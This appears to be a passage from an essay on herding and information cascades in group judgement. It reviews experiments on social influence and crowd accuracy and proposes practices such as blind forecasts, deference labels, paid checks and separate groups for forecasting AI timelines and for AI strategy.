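Individual students in Zurich must have become more accurate on average, since their estimates converged while the group's error barely changed. This follows because the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the right answer is 11 and two people guess 8 and 12. Their average, 10, is off by 1, and their own guesses are off by 3 and 1. If they move to 9 and 11, the average is still 10, but the guesses are off by only 2 and 0.

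A group can lose more accuracy if its members never answer independently. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), Frey and van de Rijt had groups of 10 to 14 people answer 30 questions with two options, such as which of two shapes was larger. In some groups, people answered in turn and saw how many earlier members had picked each option. In others, they answered without seeing these counts. On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when people answered independently, but in only 160 of 200 when they saw the counts. Individuals, however, were right more often when they saw the counts.

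Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, explain how both can be true. If three groups of three each have two members who would be right alone, six of the nine people are right, and so are all three majorities. If people answer in turn, two of the groups may become unanimously right, while in the third the mistaken member speaks first and wins over one of the others. Seven of the nine people are then right, but only two of the three majorities are, because the added right answers are in groups that already had a right majority.

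Frey and van de Rijt also ran online groups of 100. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a European University Institute summary, these groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but if the first few people got a hard question wrong, the mistaken majority lasted through all 100 answers.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found the same trade-off on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Users who looked at earlier forecasts made better individual forecasts, but they gave less weight to their private information, which made the site's average forecast less accurate. In 2015 Da and Huang hid the earlier forecasts from randomly chosen users, then revealed them and let the users revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than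 the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

Estimize switched to blind forecasts that November, and its average became somewhat more accurate over the next year. Roddel (2019) reports in *Following the crowd* that Estimize's average beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users forecast blind and 57% when they didn't.

The pilot also suggests a way for people to judge independently and still learn from each other. A group can calculate its collective view from people's first answers, then show everyone that view so they can revise their own before acting.

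This resembles Banerjee's suggestion that a group might agree to hide the first few choices, but people in his model choose only once, so those who choose early can't revise.

Conference reviewers write their reviews before reading each other's, and the organisers of a workshop on AI timelines could easily collect everyone's forecast before the first talk. This would keep the forecasts independent of the workshop's discussions, but not of *AI 2027* or Cotra's report, which many participants would have read years earlier. The practice is most useful for new questions on which nobody prominent has taken a position.

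### Saying whom you defer to

People who have already copied each other's judgements can at least say so. In the 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke suspects that all the community's knowledge about AI timelines comes from the same ten or so people, while everyone treats everyone else's date as independent. Clarke recommends saying where a date comes from and asking others where they got theirs. One sample answer is "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to".

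Suppose five people tell a newcomer that they expect advanced AI in 2030, but four of them took that date from the fifth. Her own estimate is 2042, and she trusts any independent estimate as much as her own. If she doesn't know that four of the dates were copied, she will average all six and get 2032. If they tell her, she will average only 2030 and 2042 and get 2036.

The labels prevent double counting, but they don't show what the four thought before deferring. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a later essay, recommends that anyone who adjusts a probability in response to other people's opinions also share the unadjusted one. If the four's rough estimates were 2038, 2040, 2044 and 2046, the newcomer's average would be 2040. Whether that is better than 2036 depends on how informative those rough estimates are.

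One AI forecaster tries to avoid "deference cascades" by usually stating probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to others, although their full view gives some weight to other people's views. They concede that their independent view is hard to separate from their full view, because they formed it by talking to many people.

The essay also suggests that people challenged on a borrowed view can name its source, invite critics to argue with that person, and say what would make them stop trusting the source. If the source then turns out to have made a mistake, followers know that their own view has lost its support, which restores some of the fragility that naive herding destroys.

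The case for labelling rests on reasoning and anecdotes, and the anecdotes suggest that people find it difficult. In a comment on Clarke's post, one reader recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach a certain milestone soon. They said that smart people they trusted expected it, and those people had apparently heard it from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later, so they were right to believe it, but their answers amounted to only one independent forecast.

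Another commenter pointed out that people can defer without noticing. Someone who hears technical reasons for a date may think the reasons persuaded them when they really just trusted the speaker, and so may sincerely label the view as their own. The reasons may also be one-sided, since speakers tend to pass on the arguments that support their own conclusion.

### Probabilities and reasons instead of yes or no

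People reveal more of what they know by giving a probability than by answering yes or no, and this can prevent a cascade. Banerjee accepts this for a case quite close to forecasting, in which people take turns guessing a quantity and lose more the further they are from the truth. Others can then infer each person's private information from their guess, and the guesses converge on the right answer.

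Readers need to be able to separate each person's new evidence from what that person took from others, which is difficult with bare numbers. Published reasons make it easier. If two forecasters cite Cotra's calculations, a reader can see that their forecasts rely partly on the same evidence.

Sharing reasons can also spread knowledge that sharing numbers can't. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) wondered whether the Zurich students had failed to improve as groups because they saw only numbers. They asked American undergraduates 16 factual questions. Some students worked alone throughout. Others gave a first estimate alone, then had 90 seconds to discuss it online in groups of eight to ten. After the discussion, their individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Those who worked alone did not improve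 significantly on any.

Some of this improvement would have happened even if nobody had learned anything, because people who move towards the middle of a group become more accurate on average. But discussion clearly helped on some questions. In groups whose members earned money for their own accuracy, the median error on the Earth's circumference fell from 20,500 miles to about 7,100. Many of the groups probably included somebody who roughly knew the answer and could convince the others.

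The Delphi method combines these practices. Group members send their judgements and reasons to a moderator, who circulates them without names, and everyone can then revise their judgements. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of this method. The groups did badly on "tricky" questions, which people tend to answer confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning was done by people who had been willing to say they were undecided, so a field that expects everyone to have a predicted date for AGI may lose the people who would learn the most.

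Publishing forecasters' confidence can mislead others. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier work in which people made their predictions worse after seeing how confident others were. Gürçay and colleagues assume in their model that confident people move less towards the group, but they note that some studies have found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy. A forecaster who states a probability of 95% may therefore sway others whether or not the forecaster is accurate.

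### Paying someone to check

One good public result can be stronger evidence than any number of copied opinions, but individual researchers may have too little reason to produce it. Suppose a field has adopted an idea through a cascade that has a 69% chance of being right, as in the earlier example. A thorough check would take six months and be right 90% of the time. Each researcher is about to spend a year on the idea, and will waste that year if it is wrong.

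The check raises a researcher's chance of avoiding a wasted year by about 21 percentage points, which saves two and a half months on average. No researcher would spend six months to save that much time. But if 200 researchers are in the same position, the check saves the field about 41 years of work on average. *Tools for deferring gracefully* similarly suggests, without the arithmetic, that it may be worth having one person investigate for the whole group even when nobody should do so for their own benefit alone. Funders could pay for such checks, starting with the claims that the most other work depends on.

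Everyone would then defer to the checker, who would be wrong one time in ten. A second check by someone who hadn't seen the first would catch most of those errors. The two checkers would agree 82% of the time, and when they did, they would be right almost 99% of the time.

Outside checks can settle a lot, as shown by the robots that tested published claims about drugs and genes and by the trial that ended radical mastectomy. But the β-amyloid case shows that even several contrary results may have little effect if hardly anyone cites them, so a funder might also have to pay to publicize the results.

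In AI strategy, a paid checker could recalculate a forecast or compare a popular argument with its original source. Comparing the popular argument with the text of *Superintelligence* could have settled whether Garfinkel was attacking what Bostrom wrote or what people thought he wrote. But in 2014 nobody could have checked how suddenly AI would improve, and a checker's opinion on that might have been little better than anyone else's.

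### Separate groups

A field can also keep whole groups apart until they have reached their conclusions, as Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest. Clarke grants that it may be useful for groups to work seriously from different assumptions about timelines, even though it is a problem when members of a group converge on a date for no good reason.

Separate groups also show how much a consensus depended on luck. Yang and Grenier reanalysed four experiments, using only questions that 40% to 60% of people answered correctly on their own. In the three experiments in which people answered in turn, groups tended to split into those that mostly chose the right answer and those that mostly chose the wrong one. A field that has held its discussion only once can't tell which kind of group it is. In the fourth experiment, people first answered independently and then revised their answers together, and the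 groups didn't split. Their model suggests that a split might have appeared after many more rounds.

*A normative theory of luck* concludes that a crowd can be wise as a whole even when groups within it are foolish, if influence stays within parts of the network. This fits the evidence that claims about drugs and genes replicate more often when they come from less centralised communities.

However, separate groups need many people. In Frey and van de Rijt's experiment, groups whose members answered in turn had a correct majority 80% of the time. If all the questions had been equally hard, three such groups voting together would have been right about 90% of the time. A single group whose members answered independently did just as well with a third of the people. Separate groups would be easier to create in AI strategy now than when the field employed fewer than 20 people, but groups that share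 buildings, funders and housemates are not very separate.

### The case against independence

Forming an independent judgement takes time that researchers could spend on something new. If everyone in a field re-examined every foundation, most would reach conclusions they could have read in an afternoon, and the field would make little progress. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests choosing one question a month or a year to study seriously and deferring on the rest.

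Independent opinions can also make a group's estimate worse. Suppose a specialist's forecasts are typically off by five years, while those of four colleagues who have hardly thought about the question are typically off by 20. If their errors are independent, the simple average of all five forecasts is typically off by about eight years, so the group would do better to copy the specialist. The best possible weighting reduces the error to about four and a half years, only slightly better than the specialist alone. Deference does little harm when people correctly identify who knows more. On Estimize, though, the users with the most influence were not more accurate than the others.

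If most people are wrong on their own, independence makes a wrong majority more likely. In Frey and van de Rijt's online groups of 100, 9% of majorities were right on questions that most people answered incorrectly when they answered independently, compared with 30% when people could see earlier answers. Influence helped on these questions because a few people with the right answer sometimes happened to go first. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) adds that diversity doesn't help if everyone is ignorant or if opinions are heavily skewed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) combined four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of influence depends on the spread of people's first estimates and how centralised their network is. Researchers usually can't know in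 advance whether most of them will get a question wrong.

People can also herd by reacting against an expert's views. A commenter on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which a community dismisses experts because they contradict its prevailing view. The commenter gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that deep learning can lead to AGI. If people respond to his doubts by expecting AGI even sooner, their judgements all still depend on his.

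Rewarding dissent for its own sake would make this worse, since someone who dissents to get the reward reveals nothing about the evidence. Estimize avoids the problem by rewarding bold forecasts that prove right and penalising those that prove wrong. It can score these forecasts because companies publish their earnings every quarter, whereas a forecast about AI in 2050 may go unscored for decades.

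### When the cause is careers or reputation

Most of these practices assume that people will say what they think if asked at the right moment, but people who fear for their reputation may not. Recording judgements before anyone shares them can still help on a new question. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, Bob knows what Ann said and copies her because able researchers tend to agree. If he must answer without knowing what she said, his best guess about her signal is his own signal, so he reports it honestly. But if he already knows what the leaders of his field believe, he can still copy them.

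Anonymity would remove that motive, but it would also let people be careless. Even in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, which paid students for accuracy, a few entered absurdly large numbers for fun, some of them to see how far they could move the average. The researchers had to delete these answers.

Labels are less useful against reputational herding, because a researcher who hides a doubt to protect their job is unlikely to reveal it in a label. They could help with a milder problem, the embarrassment of having no view. The essay on deferring recommends treating "I'm deferring" as a respectable answer, which would give people less reason to pretend they have a view. Stating probabilities lets a cautious dissenter say 70% where colleagues say 95%, but even that requires feeling fairly safe.

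Paid checks should work better, as long as the checker is paid the same whatever they find and doesn't depend on the field for their next job. But the evidence has to be strong. Bob would side against Ann only if he were about 88% sure the idea was sound, so a favourable check that was right 80% of the time would not make him speak up, while one that was right 90% of the time would be just enough. Separate groups reduce career pressure only if they also have separate employers and funders.

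A field could also change what it rewards. A scheme in Banerjee's model stops people from following others too early by giving the same reward to everyone who picks the right option and a heavy penalty to anyone who followed others to a wrong one. This reverses the incentive behind reputational herding. To use the scheme, a field would need someone to establish who was right and who had followed whom.

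Funders could also reward the group's success instead of the individual's. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), people who were paid for their own accuracy moved towards the group's average, and the group's estimate got worse. When they were paid for the group's accuracy, their opinions became more diverse and the group did better. Gürçay and colleagues compared the same two kinds of payment and found little difference, so a funder shouldn't expect too much from this alone.

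These practices would do little for a topic that people avoid because it has no jobs. A researcher may already have said openly that the topic is more promising than their own, but would need a grant to work on it.
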